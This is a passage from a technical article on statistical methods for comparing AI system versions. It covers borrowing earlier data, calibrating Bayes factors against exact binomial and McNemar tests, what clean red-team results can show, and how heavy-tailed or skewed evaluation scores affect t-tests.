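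Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate the proof with a planned trial of 40 children, which tests whether more than 20% respond to a drug. An earlier trial found 12 responders among 40 adults. Without borrowing the adult data, the test requires 13 responders among the children and has a Type I error rate of 4.3%. Giving the adults half weight in the prior lowers the requirement to 12 responders and raises the error rate to 8.8%. A dynamic borrowing method lowers it to 11 and raises the error rate to 16%. If the researchers tighten the Bayesian criterion until the error rate is below 5% again, both methods require 13 responders, the same as the test that ignored the adults.

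They also construct a method that borrows from a larger adult trial, with a response rate of 30%, only when the children's response rate is exactly the same. Because of calibration, the drug counts as effective with 12 responders or with 16 or more, but not with 13, 14 or 15. This test controls the Type I error rate but has less power than the simple test, and no doctor would accept its results.

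Fauvel and colleagues checked the theory with a simulation based on six drugs, including two with continuous outcomes. For each design, they tried 56 combinations of a borrowing method and its settings, and compared each with a standard test that had the same actual Type I error rate. The difference in power was below one percentage point in 93.6% of comparisons, and borrowing lost more than two points in 2.0%.

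The largest gain was 10.9 points, for a drug with a pass/fail outcome. The standard test in that design was far from the most powerful one, so the theorem did not rule out a gain. The gain also depended on assuming the right response rate in the control group. When Fauvel and colleagues let this rate vary by up to five percentage points and gave the standard test the same worst-case error rate, the gain fell to at most 1.7 points.

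Borrowing appears to add far more power when the error rates aren't matched. In one design with 47 participants per group, pooling the old and new trials raised power from 11% to 60%. But in four of the six case studies, methods that borrowed all the earlier data had Type I error rates between 77% and 100%, because the earlier evidence was strong enough to outweigh any result from the new trial. An evaluator who builds a strong prior from a run of successful AI updates similarly risks finding another improvement almost regardless of the scores.

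### When earlier data do help

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues describe one exception in which borrowing from earlier data can add power without raising the Type I error rate. This can happen if the earlier data come from the same distribution as the current data and the error rate is calculated treating both as random. They consider this rare in medicine, since it amounts to treating both sets of patients as one trial.

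It may be less rare in AI evaluation. A saved version of a model does not change, and the evaluator can often run it again on new tasks from the same source, with the same settings and the same judge. Suppose the evaluator can collect only eight scores from the new version and has only eight from the old one. A two-sample t-test detects a difference of one standard deviation 46% of the time. With 72 more scores from the old version, the power rises to 76%. This gain needs no prior, but it does require that nothing else has changed. If the old scores came from a different judge or a smaller token budget, their average may be wrong for the current comparison, and the larger sample will make the wrong estimate look more precise.

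Another exception is when the evaluator tests several hypotheses together, such as a difference in each of five categories of harm. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (Sauer, Ritz and Kieser, 2026) studies the medical equivalent, a trial that tests one drug on several types of tumour, where the analysis of each type can borrow information from the others. It gives a counterexample showing that, in general, no uniformly most powerful test exists for such a trial, so the earlier proof does not apply. For some patterns of true effects, borrowing detects more of them than separate tests do.

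Here too, the gain can come with more false positives. When most subgroups respond to the drug and one does not, the responding subgroups pull up the estimate for the other and can make the drug appear to work there. In a safety evaluation, a new version that improved in four categories could falsely appear to have improved in the fifth. Sauer and colleagues tuned one borrowing method in several ways and found higher Type I error rates in at least some scenarios. They recommend separate classical tests for researchers who must control the error rate in every subgroup. With many subgroups and many patients, all their tuning criteria led to no borrowing.

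### Accepting a stated increase in false alarms

Most of these statisticians do not conclude that researchers should ignore earlier data. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue that researchers who want to use it should give up strict control of the Type I error rate. If the earlier results are reliable, borrowing from them makes the final decision more likely to be right, and controlling the error rate in implausible situations may not be worth the lost power. Borrowing can also improve the estimate of the difference. In simulations by Fauvel and colleagues, it reduced the average squared error when the old and new effects agreed, but this benefit shrank as they diverged.

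*Principled Type I Error Rate Inflation in Two-Arm Clinical Trial Designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the increase in the Type I error rate in advance. It covers trials with earlier information about the control group only, which corresponds to having a good record for the old version and none for the new one. If the old version's true mean differs from its record, the Type I error rate under full borrowing can be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, when the old version scores higher than its record suggests, the prior pulls its estimated mean down, which makes the new version look better by comparison.

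Their method first calculates, for the observed control mean, which significance level would make a classical test reach the same decision as the Bayesian one. It then keeps this level between two limits:

$$\kappa=\max\big(\min(\kappa_{\text{Bayes}},\,\alpha_{\text{up}}),\,\alpha_{\text{low}}\big).$$

In the simulations, the nominal one-sided rate is 0.025 and the limits are 0.075 and 0.01, so the cut-off for the standardised difference can move between 1.44 and 2.33 instead of staying at 1.96. The upper limit keeps the Type I error rate at or below 7.5%, however misleading the record is, and the lower limit restricts the loss of power. A second version of the method returns to the classical cut-off when the conflict becomes very large.

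Calderazzo and colleagues also report the error rate averaged over the prior for the control mean. If that prior is accurate, full borrowing has the same average Type I error rate as the classical test, exactly 2.5%, and more power for every positive effect. Fowlie's theorem provides this kind of guarantee. An organisation with a long, consistent record for the old version might reasonably accept that guarantee, together with a cap in case the record is wrong.

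Kopp-Schneider and colleagues note that if a method borrows earlier data about the difference itself and accepts more false alarms, its power cannot exceed that of the most powerful test at the same higher error rate. The evaluator can run that test without any earlier data. In the eight-task example, raising the t-test's one-sided error rate from 2.5% to 7.5% increases its power to detect an improvement of one standard deviation from 68% to about 88%, which is the most a borrowing method with a 7.5% error rate can achieve.

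## Pass/fail results and red-team trials

In most red-team attempts, the system either refuses or fails. For normally distributed scores, the t-test is the uniformly most powerful unbiased test. For two failure rates, the only such test decides borderline results at random. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2017) gives an example in which one group has 1 success in 6 and the other has 7 in 9. The test declares a difference in 70.3% of runs on these data, so two analysts have a 41.7% chance of reaching opposite conclusions. No evaluator would accept this, but among tests that always give the same result for the same data, none is best for every pair of failure rates, so the choice of test can affect power.

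### The Bayes factor for two failure rates

Suppose system A fails in $x_A$ of $n_A$ independent attempts and system B in $x_B$ of $n_B$. If A has failure rate $\theta$, the probability of $x_A$ failures is $\binom{n_A}{x_A}\theta^{x_A}(1-\theta)^{n_A-x_A}$. As in the calculation for AISI's two checkpoints, the hypothesis of a difference gives each system its own rate, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Averaging over this prior gives

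$$\int_0^1\binom{n_A}{x_A}\theta^{x_A}(1-\theta)^{n_A-x_A}\,\mathrm d\theta=\frac{1}{n_A+1},$$

so every count from 0 to $n_A$ has the same probability. The same holds for B, and the pair of counts has probability $1/[(n_A+1)(n_B+1)]$.

Under the null hypothesis, both systems share one rate. With $N=n_A+n_B$ attempts and $s=x_A+x_B$ failures in total, the same integral gives a probability of

$$\binom{n_A}{x_A}\binom{n_B}{x_B}\Big/\left[(N+1)\binom{N}{s}\right].$$

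The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two:

$$BF_{10}=\frac{N+1}{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)}\cdot\frac{\binom{N}{s}}{\binom{n_A}{x_A}\binom{n_B}{x_B}}.$$

Statisticians call this a beta-binomial Bayes factor because the uniform prior is a beta distribution. Other beta priors, such as one that favours low failure rates, also give a closed form.

The second fraction is the reciprocal of a probability used in Fisher's exact test, the standard classical test for small counts. Fisher's test takes the total number of failures as given and calculates the probability of each way of dividing them between the systems if the systems were equal. The Bayes factor is a constant divided by that probability for the observed division, so the two methods will usually rank results similarly.

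### Calibration by listing every result

Six attempts per system allow seven possible counts for each, and therefore 49 possible pairs of counts, or tables. An evaluator can calibrate the Bayes factor without simulation by following these steps:

1. Compute the Bayes factor for all 49 tables and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Starting from the top, add tables to the rejection region, which is the set of results that will count as a difference. Tables with equal Bayes factors enter together.
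3. After each addition, calculate the probability of the whole region for every shared failure rate from 0 to 1, and note the largest value.
4. Stop before that value exceeds α.

The next table shows the six highest Bayes factors. "0–4" means that one system failed none of its attempts and the other failed four, in either order. The last column gives the largest Type I error rate if the evaluator counts that row and all the rows above it as differences.

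| Failures | Tables | BF10 | Fisher's p-value | t | Largest Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 2 | 245 | 0.002 | infinite | 0.05% |
| 0–5, 1–6 | 4 | 35.0 | 0.015 | 5.00 | 0.6% |
| 0–4, 2–6 | 4 | 8.8 | 0.061 | 3.16 | 2.1% |
| 1–5 | 2 | 6.8 | 0.080 | 2.83 | 3.9% |
| 0–3, 3–6 | 4 | 2.9 | 0.18 | 2.24 | 6.8% |
| 1–4, 2–5 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.24 | 1.86 | 14.6% |

With α = 0.05, the calibrated Bayes factor rejects the null hypothesis for the 12 tables in the first four rows. Its Type I error rate is highest when both systems fail half the time. All $2^{12}=4096$ sequences of twelve outcomes are then equally probable, and 158 of them produce one of those tables, so the maximum error rate is 158/4096, or 3.9%.

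Fisher's test rejects only the six tables in the first two rows, and its error rate never exceeds 0.6%. The ordinary t-test, with failures scored as 1 and passes as 0, rejects 16 tables. Its cut-off for ten degrees of freedom is 2.228, and a result of 0–3 gives $t$ = 2.236, just above it. This raises the t-test's error rate to a maximum of 6.8%, when both systems fail in about 30% of attempts.

These differences greatly affect power. If one version fails 90% of the time and the other 20%, Fisher's test detects the difference with probability 0.44, the calibrated Bayes factor with probability 0.74 and the t-test with probability 0.78. The t-test's advantage over the Bayes factor comes entirely from the four extra tables that push its error rate above 5%.

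The calibrated test leaves 1.1 percentage points of its allowance unused because the next four tables tie at 2.9. An evaluator more worried about deterioration could decide in advance to add only the two of these in which the new version fails more often. The error rate would then be at most 4.9%, and the power to detect a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 90% would be 0.78, the same as the t-test's.

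### One assumed failure rate or all of them

The third step covers every shared failure rate because the evaluator does not know the true one, and simulating at a single assumed rate can understate the false-alarm rate. If the evaluator assumes that both versions fail in 10% of attempts, all 20 tables in the list qualify, with a calculated false-alarm rate of 1.8%. But if both versions actually fail in 50% of attempts, the same test raises a false alarm in 14.6% of comparisons.

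The 20-table test is still legitimate if the evaluator can be sure that the shared failure rate is no higher than 15%, because its error rate is then at most 4.1%. A procedure by Roger Berger and Dennis Boos gets some of this benefit by using the data to narrow the range of rates considered. As Fay and Hunsberger describe it, the analyst finds a very wide confidence interval for the shared rate, takes the largest p-value over the rates in that interval only, and adds the small probability that the interval misses the true rate.

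Some Bayesian methods instead average the error rate over the null hypothesis's prior. Kelter and Pawel (2025), in *Bayesian Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, define the "Bayesian type-I-error rate" this way for a single group compared with a fixed rate, and calculate it numerically to avoid the random error of a simulation. When the null hypothesis is one exact rate, there is nothing to average over, so their definition agrees with the classical one. The definitions differ when two systems share an unknown rate. In the six-attempt example, the 16 tables that the t-test rejects have an average error rate of 4.6% over the uniform prior. An evaluator who calibrated to the average would therefore keep all 16 in the rejection region, even though the worst-case error rate is 6.8%.

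*Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (Kelter, 2026) extends the method to two groups and, as an example, lists all 36 possible outcomes for five patients per group. Twelve of them have a Bayes factor above 3. If both groups have a true success rate of 50%, the chance of getting one of these twelve is 10.9%, which is the Type I error rate for a cut-off of 3. With six attempts per system, the same cut-off gives an error rate of at most 3.9%. A cut-off that controls the error rate at one sample size may therefore not control it with one fewer attempt per system.

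The average and worst-case error rates can differ much more in a directional test. Kelter considers the null hypothesis that a new treatment is no better than the old one, with eight patients per group and a Bayes factor cut-off of 3. The average error rate is 5%, but the worst case is 32.7%. The average is low because this null hypothesis includes treatments far worse than the old one, which almost never look better by chance. The worst case occurs when the treatments are equal or nearly so. With uniform priors, a Bayes factor of 3 in this test means only a 75% probability that the new treatment is better, and chance often produces that result when there is no difference.

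A larger sample does not remove the problem. Kelter's *Bayesian calibration of two-arm one-stage Bayes factor designs with binary endpoints*, a guide to software for such designs, applies the same test to a brain-tumour trial with 43 patients in one arm and 81 in the other. The average error rate is 2.1%, but the worst case is 28.7%. The software lets users control the average, the worst case or both. Controlling the worst case is safer when comparing two versions of an AI system, since successive versions often have similar failure rates.

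### Where the gain over Fisher's test comes from

The calibrated Bayes factor detects the difference between failure rates of 90% and 20% far more often than Fisher's test, but other statistics do equally well after the same calibration. Boschloo's test ranks the possible 2×2 tables by Fisher's p-value, then makes the rejection region as large as it can while keeping the Type I error within the limit at every shared failure rate. In the table above, Fisher's p-values rank the rows in the same order as the Bayes factors do, so Boschloo's test rejects the null hypothesis for the same 12 outcomes and has the same power of 0.74.

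With six attempts per system, Barnard's test also selects the same 12 tables. It usually ranks tables by the difference in failure rates divided by the standard error of that difference under the null hypothesis. Barnard also proposed a version that builds the rejection region step by step, adding whichever tables raise the worst-case error rate least, and this version selects the same 12 tables. The t-test does too if the evaluator raises its cut-off from 2.228 to, say, 2.5. The gain over Fisher's test in this example therefore comes from the calibration and not from the Bayes factor.

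Mehta and Senchaudhuri (2003), in *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials*, explain why Fisher's test loses power. In their example, a vaccine trial, 7 of 15 vaccinated people and 12 of 15 people given a placebo became infected. Fisher's test is based only on the possible results with 19 infections in total. Because there are few of these, the p-value changes in large steps, and the test's actual Type I error rate is usually well below the permitted rate. Barnard's test is based on all 256 possible results, so its p-value changes in smaller steps, although it has to be calculated at the shared infection rate that makes it largest. The one-sided p-value is 0.064 with Fisher's test and 0.034 with Barnard's.

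With uniform priors, the two-sided Bayes factor for the vaccine trial is 2.3, which is only weak evidence of a difference. The result is nevertheless significant in a one-sided Barnard's test.

The loss also explains why adding an observation to each group can lower power in small samples. For true rates of 1% and 80%, Fay and Hunsberger calculate that a one-sided Fisher's test at the 2.5% level has 71.7% power with five observations per group but only 63.2% with six. Power falls because a result of 0–4 is significant with five per group but not with six.

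The 2019 version of *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* notes that Boschloo's test is uniformly more powerful than Fisher's. The "mid-p" adjustment can recover power without a full calibration by counting only half the probability of the observed table. With six attempts per system, doubling the one-sided mid-p value again gives the same 12 tables, but the adjustment does not guarantee the error rate at other sample sizes.

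Frank Yates defended Fisher's approach in 1984. He argued that the total number of failures gives almost no information about which group is worse, so the analysis should treat it as fixed, and that researchers should report p-values instead of judging tests by their power at a fixed level. According to Fay and Hunsberger, most of the statisticians who discussed his paper agreed, including Barnard. The argument has some force for a researcher interpreting a single experiment, but less for an organisation that has set a 5% limit on false alarms and wants to find as many real differences as that limit allows. With six attempts, the false-alarm rate of Fisher's test is barely an eighth of that limit.

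### Ten to fifty attempts per system

In *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025) compare exact tests at several sample sizes. They use a one-sided level of 2.5%, the same as each half of a symmetrical two-sided test at 5%. Besides Fisher's test, they include two tests with Berger and Boos's adjustment, one based on Fisher's mid-p value and one on the same standardised difference as Barnard's test. Their own test uses an optimisation program to find the rejection region with the highest average power while keeping the worst-case error rate below the limit. The average gives equal weight to every pair of rates in which the new treatment is better.

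The following table gives some of their results for groups of equal size.

| Attempts per system | True rates | Fisher | Adjusted mid-p | Adjusted standardised difference | Optimised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% and 61% | 65% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 25 | 1% and 27% | 66% | 77% | 84% | 80% |
| 25 | 20% and 58% | 74% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| 50 | 1% and 15% | 64% | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| 50 | 30% and 58% | 77% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

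On average over all pairs of rates, the optimised test gains 9.8 percentage points over Fisher's test with ten attempts per system, 4.7 with 25 and 3.1 with 50. Fisher's test does particularly badly when one of the rates is close to zero, which is often the case in safety evaluations.

At ten attempts per system, all the tests except Fisher's have the same power for every pair of rates. They declare a difference if the counts differ by at least five, or if they are 0–4 or 6–10. Listing the tables shows that the two-sided Bayes factor with uniform priors, calibrated at 5%, has the same rejection region. The Bayes factor is 4.0 for a result of 0–4. Also rejecting at 1–5, the result with the next-highest Bayes factor (2.7), would take the error rate above 5%. The t-test with its standard cut-off of 2.10 has the same region too. Its Type I error rate is at most 4.2%, so the evaluator gains nothing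 by replacing it with a Bayes factor at this sample size.

The results of Baas and colleagues also limit how much power a Bayes factor could add in larger samples. A calibrated Bayes factor with uniform priors cannot have higher average power than their optimised test, provided it never rejects the null hypothesis for one table of results while accepting it for a more extreme one. The optimised test's average power is only 0.5 points higher than that of the adjusted standardised difference with 25 attempts per system, and 0.2 points higher with 50. Its advantage over a recalibrated t-test should be similar, because on pass/fail data the t statistic always rises with the standardised difference.

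The choice of statistic can still matter for particular rates. With 25 attempts and rates of 1% and 27%, the adjusted standardised difference has 84% power and the optimised test 80%. An evaluator who expects rates near these could use the weighted version of the test that Baas and colleagues offer, with a prior that gives those rates more weight. Their program can take up to two hours for a trial with 300 participants, but it needs to run only once for each combination of sample sizes and significance level.

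### Both versions on the same prompts

If both versions face the same prompts, the informative results are the discordant pairs, where exactly one version fails. Suppose there are $m$ discordant pairs and the old version is the one that fails in $b$ of them. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so the probability of $b$ is $\binom{m}{b}/2^m$. Under the alternative, the share that goes against the old version can take any value, and a uniform prior on it gives each count from 0 to $m$ a probability of $1/(m+1)$. If the prior for the total number of discordant pairs is the same under both hypotheses, it cancels, leaving

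$$BF_{10}=\frac{2^m}{(m+1)\binom{m}{b}}.$$

The exact McNemar test, which OpenAI used in its system card, uses the same null probabilities. Its p-value is the probability under the null of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

| Split of discordant pairs | BF10 | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 5.3 | 0.063 |
| 6 to 0 | 9.1 | 0.031 |
| 7 to 1 | 3.6 | 0.070 |
| 8 to 1 | 5.7 | 0.039 |

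For a fixed number $m$ of discordant pairs, the Bayes factor and the p-value rank the splits identically, so calibrating the Bayes factor separately for each $m$ gives the McNemar test. But the evaluator does not choose $m$, just as the red team in the six-attempt example did not choose the total number of failures, so calibrating over all possible values of $m$ together can recover some power.

With ten shared prompts, the McNemar test has a Type I error rate of at most 2.6%, whatever the true share of discordant pairs. A test that ranks all possible results by the Bayes factor and keeps the worst-case error rate below 5% also rejects the null hypothesis when the discordant pairs split 5 to 0 or 7 to 1, which raises the largest error rate to 4.2%. If each prompt has a 60% chance that only the old version fails and a 5% chance that only the new one does, the McNemar test detects the difference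 with probability 0.46 and the calibrated Bayes factor with probability 0.62.

The other tests compare much as they did for separate attempts. Calibrating McNemar's p-value over all values of $m$ gives the same test as calibrating the Bayes factor. The ordinary paired t-test also rejects a split of 4 to 0, for which $t$ = 2.45 against a cut-off of 2.26. This raises its power to 0.67 and its largest error rate to 5.3%. An evaluator could reasonably regard such a small excess over 5% as harmless, but would need to calculate it first.

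All these calculations assume that each prompt contributes one independent result, so repeated attempts on the same prompt need a different analysis. They also assume that the evaluator fixed the number of prompts in advance rather than stopping when the results looked convincing.

### Intervals for the size of the difference

An evaluator usually needs to know how large the difference between two systems could be, as well as whether one exists. An interval for the difference gives a range of plausible sizes. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of two models on 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions each and checked how often various intervals contained the true difference. They drew 100 sets of true success rates and generated 200 data sets from each at every sample size.

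For models tested independently, the usual interval based on the normal distribution contained the true difference much less often than it should have when there were few questions. An interval for the ratio of the models' odds of success, derived from Fisher's test, was too wide. To help explain this, Bowyer and colleagues cite Patricia Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis whose priors assume the most extreme difference in one direction, with one model perfect and the other always wrong. Stronger evidence is therefore needed to show a difference in the other direction. Bayesian intervals with uniform priors had close to the intended coverage at every sample size.

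Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of results for models tested on the same questions, usually with positive correlation between the results. All the non-Bayesian intervals they tried fell well short of their stated coverage in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation, or a simpler one that ignores the pairing if the evaluator can accept a wider interval.

These experiments are good evidence against the normal approximation, but they favour the Bayesian intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis used as its prior. Under that condition, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average, by construction. As with Kelter's error rates, good average coverage does not guarantee good coverage at every success rate. When they repeated the simulations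 with other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones, and often better in small samples. An evaluator can therefore use Bayesian intervals to describe the likely size of a difference, while relying on an enumerated test if the 5% limit must hold for every shared failure rate.

### When nothing fails

A red team often finds no failures, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5%, the usual threshold, and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. That rate is 39% after six attempts without a failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. Lowering it to 1% requires 299 attempts without a failure.

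Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the laboratory of the security company APIsec, uses a likelihood ratio to measure what a clean result shows. For two candidate failure rates, $p_u$ for an unsafe system and a lower $p_s$ for an acceptable one, the ratio is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

A clean result, meaning no failures, on 520 prompts (the size of the benchmark AdvBench) is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. Someone who gave each rate a 50% probability would lower the probability of the higher rate only to 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can be informative about common failures but not about rare, catastrophic ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot shift the odds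 by a factor of two in favour of a halved failure rate if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

Comparing two versions that both have clean records is harder still. If each passes 100 attempts, the Bayes factor with uniform priors favours equal failure rates by 51 to 1, but this is not strong evidence that the new version is no more dangerous. If one version fails in 1% of attempts and the other in 0.1%, the probability that both pass all 100 is 33%, the same as if both failed in 0.55%. An evaluator therefore cannot tell equal rates from a tenfold difference using these results. The ratio depends heavily on the prior, as it does for small differences in continuous scores. With a beta prior that has an average failure rate of 1%, it falls to 1.3 to 1.

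Calibration prevents a false alarm here but does not increase power. When both versions get the same number of attempts, a two-sided 5% test that treats them alike can declare a version with no failures safer only if the other fails at least four times. If the old version fails in 1% of attempts, the evaluator needs about 400 attempts of that version to expect four failures.

More effective attacks can reduce the number of attempts needed. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against an unsafe system 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then favours safety by 9 to 1, and two by 81 to 1. If the campaign would instead succeed against the safe system 85% of the time, five failed campaigns would favour safety by less than 8 to 1. An informative campaign must therefore succeed often against unsafe systems and much less often against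 safe ones. These rates are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to estimate them by running the same campaign against systems known to be safe or unsafe.

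## Heavy-tailed and skewed scores

The cut-off of 2.48 for eight paired tasks gives a 5% Type I error rate if the per-task differences follow a normal distribution. Extreme values are rare in a normal distribution, with only about one in 16,000 values lying more than four standard deviations from the mean. Many evaluation scores are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common, or skewed, meaning extreme values fall mostly on one side. The error rate is then above or below 5%, depending on the shape of the scores and the design of the comparison.

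### Scores with extreme values

Token use by AI agents is a well-documented example. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mean and median tokens per run in 90 combinations of model, software and benchmark, and the mean was higher in 89 of them. In one combination, the most expensive 5% of runs used about 83% of all tokens. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports a median of 54,000 tokens, a mean of 110,000 and a standard deviation 1.47 times the mean. Detecting a 50% change in mean token use at that spread takes about 136 runs per version, according to the sample-size formula.

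Token use can still be heavily skewed when it is compared task by task. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) measured the ratio of tokens agents used with written instructions for a task to tokens used without them. The median ratio was 1.09 but the mean was 1.91, and on one task the agent used 22 times as many tokens with the instructions.

Harm severity scores follow a similar pattern. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored the responses of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average harm score, 0.158, but it averaged 1.689 on its worst 5% of prompts, so those prompts supplied more than half of its total. The worst 5% supplied about a fifth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest average. As a system becomes safer, its average may depend on fewer prompts, and a set of 20 prompts would contain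 only one of the worst 5% on average.

Part of this tail comes from SHARP's logarithmic scale, which turns a harm score of 0.9 into 2.3 and one of 0.99 into 4.6. The same responses would look less extreme on the original scale. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results, because a t-test can lead to different conclusions on the two scales.

The number of turns before a system fails in a conversation can also be cut off by the end of the test. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a conversation counts as failed at the first turn whose safety score falls below a threshold, and the test stops after ten turns. If a conversation stays safe throughout, the evaluator knows only that any failure would have come later. Recording it as "10" hides the difference between a system that would fail at turn 12 and one that would fail at turn 50. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found that the risk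 of failure changes during a conversation, so an evaluator cannot assume the simple distribution that a constant risk would produce.

### One outlier in eight tasks

In the running example, the new version's scores differ from the old version's by 4, 7, −2, 9, 3, 6, −1 and 6 points. If the difference of 9 had been 60, the new version's average lead would be larger, but the evidence from the t-test and the Bayes factor would be weaker.

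| | Original scores | 9 changed to 60 | That task removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 4.0 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.9 | 20.3 | 3.5 |
| t | 2.94 | 1.44 | 2.45 |
| p-value of the t-test | 0.022 | 0.19 | 0.0497 |
| BF10 with σ = 1 | 4.94 | 0.83 | 2.66 |
| p-value from flipping signs | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.078 |

The outlier multiplies the mean by 2.6 but the standard deviation by 5.3, so $t$ falls by half. Making the outlier larger would not help. If one difference $X$ is much larger than the other seven, the mean and its standard error are both about $X/8$, so $t$ approaches 1 and the Bayes factor approaches 0.53. With a difference of 60 in the set, even if all eight differences were positive, $t$ would be only 1.58 and the Bayes factor 0.97, well below the cut-off of 2.48.

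The last row of the table compares the observed total with the totals the same eight numbers would give if their signs were random. If the versions are interchangeable, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs are equally likely. A pattern reaches the original total of 32 or more only if its negative values add up to 3 or less in size. Five patterns do: no negative values, only the 1, only the 2, only the 3, or the 1 and the 2. Another five give −32 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. Changing 9 to 60 raises the observed total to 83, but the same ten patterns are at least as extreme, so the p-value doesn't change.

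Removing the outlier and running the usual test on the other seven tasks raises the Bayes factor from 0.83 to 2.66, just above the cut-off of 2.64 for seven tasks. But an evaluator who decides this after seeing the scores can choose the verdict. *Truncating the Likelihood Allows Outlier Exclusion Without Overestimating the Evidence* warns that excluding outliers can inflate the Bayes factor and the Type I error rate. It proposes changing the model to account for the excluded range. The evaluator should also read the outlier's transcript, because a difference of 60 points may be a judge's mistake or the most important result in the evaluation.

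### Symmetric heavy tails

If extreme differences are equally likely in both directions, the t-test usually raises too few false alarms and misses more real differences. Suppose each of eight tasks has a 5% chance of producing a huge difference in a random direction, and the other differences are normal. With one, two or three huge values, $t$ cannot get much above 2.05, which is below the cut-off of 2.365. The test therefore almost never detects a difference unless the sample has no huge values, which happens 66% of the time. Its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 3.3%, and its power to detect a difference of one standard deviation (measured on the ordinary tasks) falls from 68% to about 45%. The closed-form Bayes factor with a cut-off of 2.48 leads to the same decisions, so it has the same rates.

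On heavy-tailed data, the t-test can reject a true null hypothesis less often than its nominal level. In a simulation from Saint Louis University course notes, which used 10,000 samples of 30 values from a very heavy-tailed distribution, the test rejected a true null in 8.7% of samples at a nominal 10% level and in 0.5% at a nominal 1% level. Cook (2019) also warns, in *Fat tails and the t test*, that the t-test loses power on such data.

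However, the t-test is conservative for long-tailed symmetric data only if the critical value is large enough. Benjamini (1983) proved this in *Is the t test really conservative when the parent distribution is long-tailed?* and gave examples of too many false alarms at lower critical values. A single huge outlier, for example, pulls $t$ towards 1 or −1, which prevents a rejection if the critical value is 2.365 but would cause one if it were 0.9. This is seldom a concern at α = 0.05, but an evaluator who chooses a much higher α to avoid missing a deterioration cannot assume that heavy tails make the test conservative.

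### Skew and unequal groups

When two versions have the same skewed distribution, much of the skew cancels in the difference between their means if they have the same number of scores, but not if one has far fewer. Suppose a harm score is 100 on 5% of tasks and 0 on the rest, for both versions. A two-sample t-test has a false alarm rate of 0.2% with 12 scores from each version, and 9% with 5 scores from the new version and 20 from the old.

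Most of these false alarms come from samples with one severe result among the five new scores and none among the twenty old ones. For such a sample, the t-test gives $t$ = 2.14 and a p-value of 0.043, and the Bayes factor is 2.49, above its normal cut-off of 2.24. But if we shuffle the 25 scores, the severe one lands in the group of five a fifth of the time, so the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests. These false alarms make the new version look more harmful, but they would make it look safer if the old version had the five scores.

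Welch's test avoids this error but can produce a worse one. For the same group sizes, its false-alarm rate is 1.2% when 5% of scores are severe, but about 20% when 20% are severe. In the second case, the five new scores are all zero about a third of the time. Welch's test then estimates the new version's variance as zero, and four severe results among the twenty old scores are enough for significance. Student's test has a false-alarm rate of 4.7% when 20% of scores are severe. Curtis (2024), in *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*, warns users of the R statistics software that Welch's test is more sensitive than Student's to violations of distributional assumptions in real data.

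Pairing protects against skew only if the per-task differences are symmetric. Suppose a new version gains about 3 points on 95% of tasks but loses 57 on the other 5%, leaving its mean unchanged. A random sample of eight tasks has a 66% chance of including none of the large losses. All eight differences are then close to +3, and any of these tests will show a clear improvement. An evaluator would need 59 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one large loss.

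The t-test can be inaccurate even when scores are limited to a fixed range. *On the T-test* (Novak, 2020) shows that the normal and Student approximations for the t statistic can fail even when the data are bounded and have a variance of 1. For any number of tasks an evaluator plans, a severe failure can be rare enough for the sample to miss it but common enough to affect the true mean score.

### Tests that respond to spread

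Heavy tails affect tests of variances much more than tests of means. George Box made this point in 1953. In large samples of $n$ independent scores, the variance of the logarithm of $s^2$ is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln s^2)\approx\frac{\kappa-1}{n},$$

where $\kappa$, the kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the standardised scores. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for the double exponential, a symmetric distribution with moderately heavy tails. The F-test assumes the normal value, so with double exponential scores the logarithm of the variance ratio varies √2.5 = 1.58 times as much as the test allows. A nominal 5% test then raises a false alarm about 21% of the time, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that rate.

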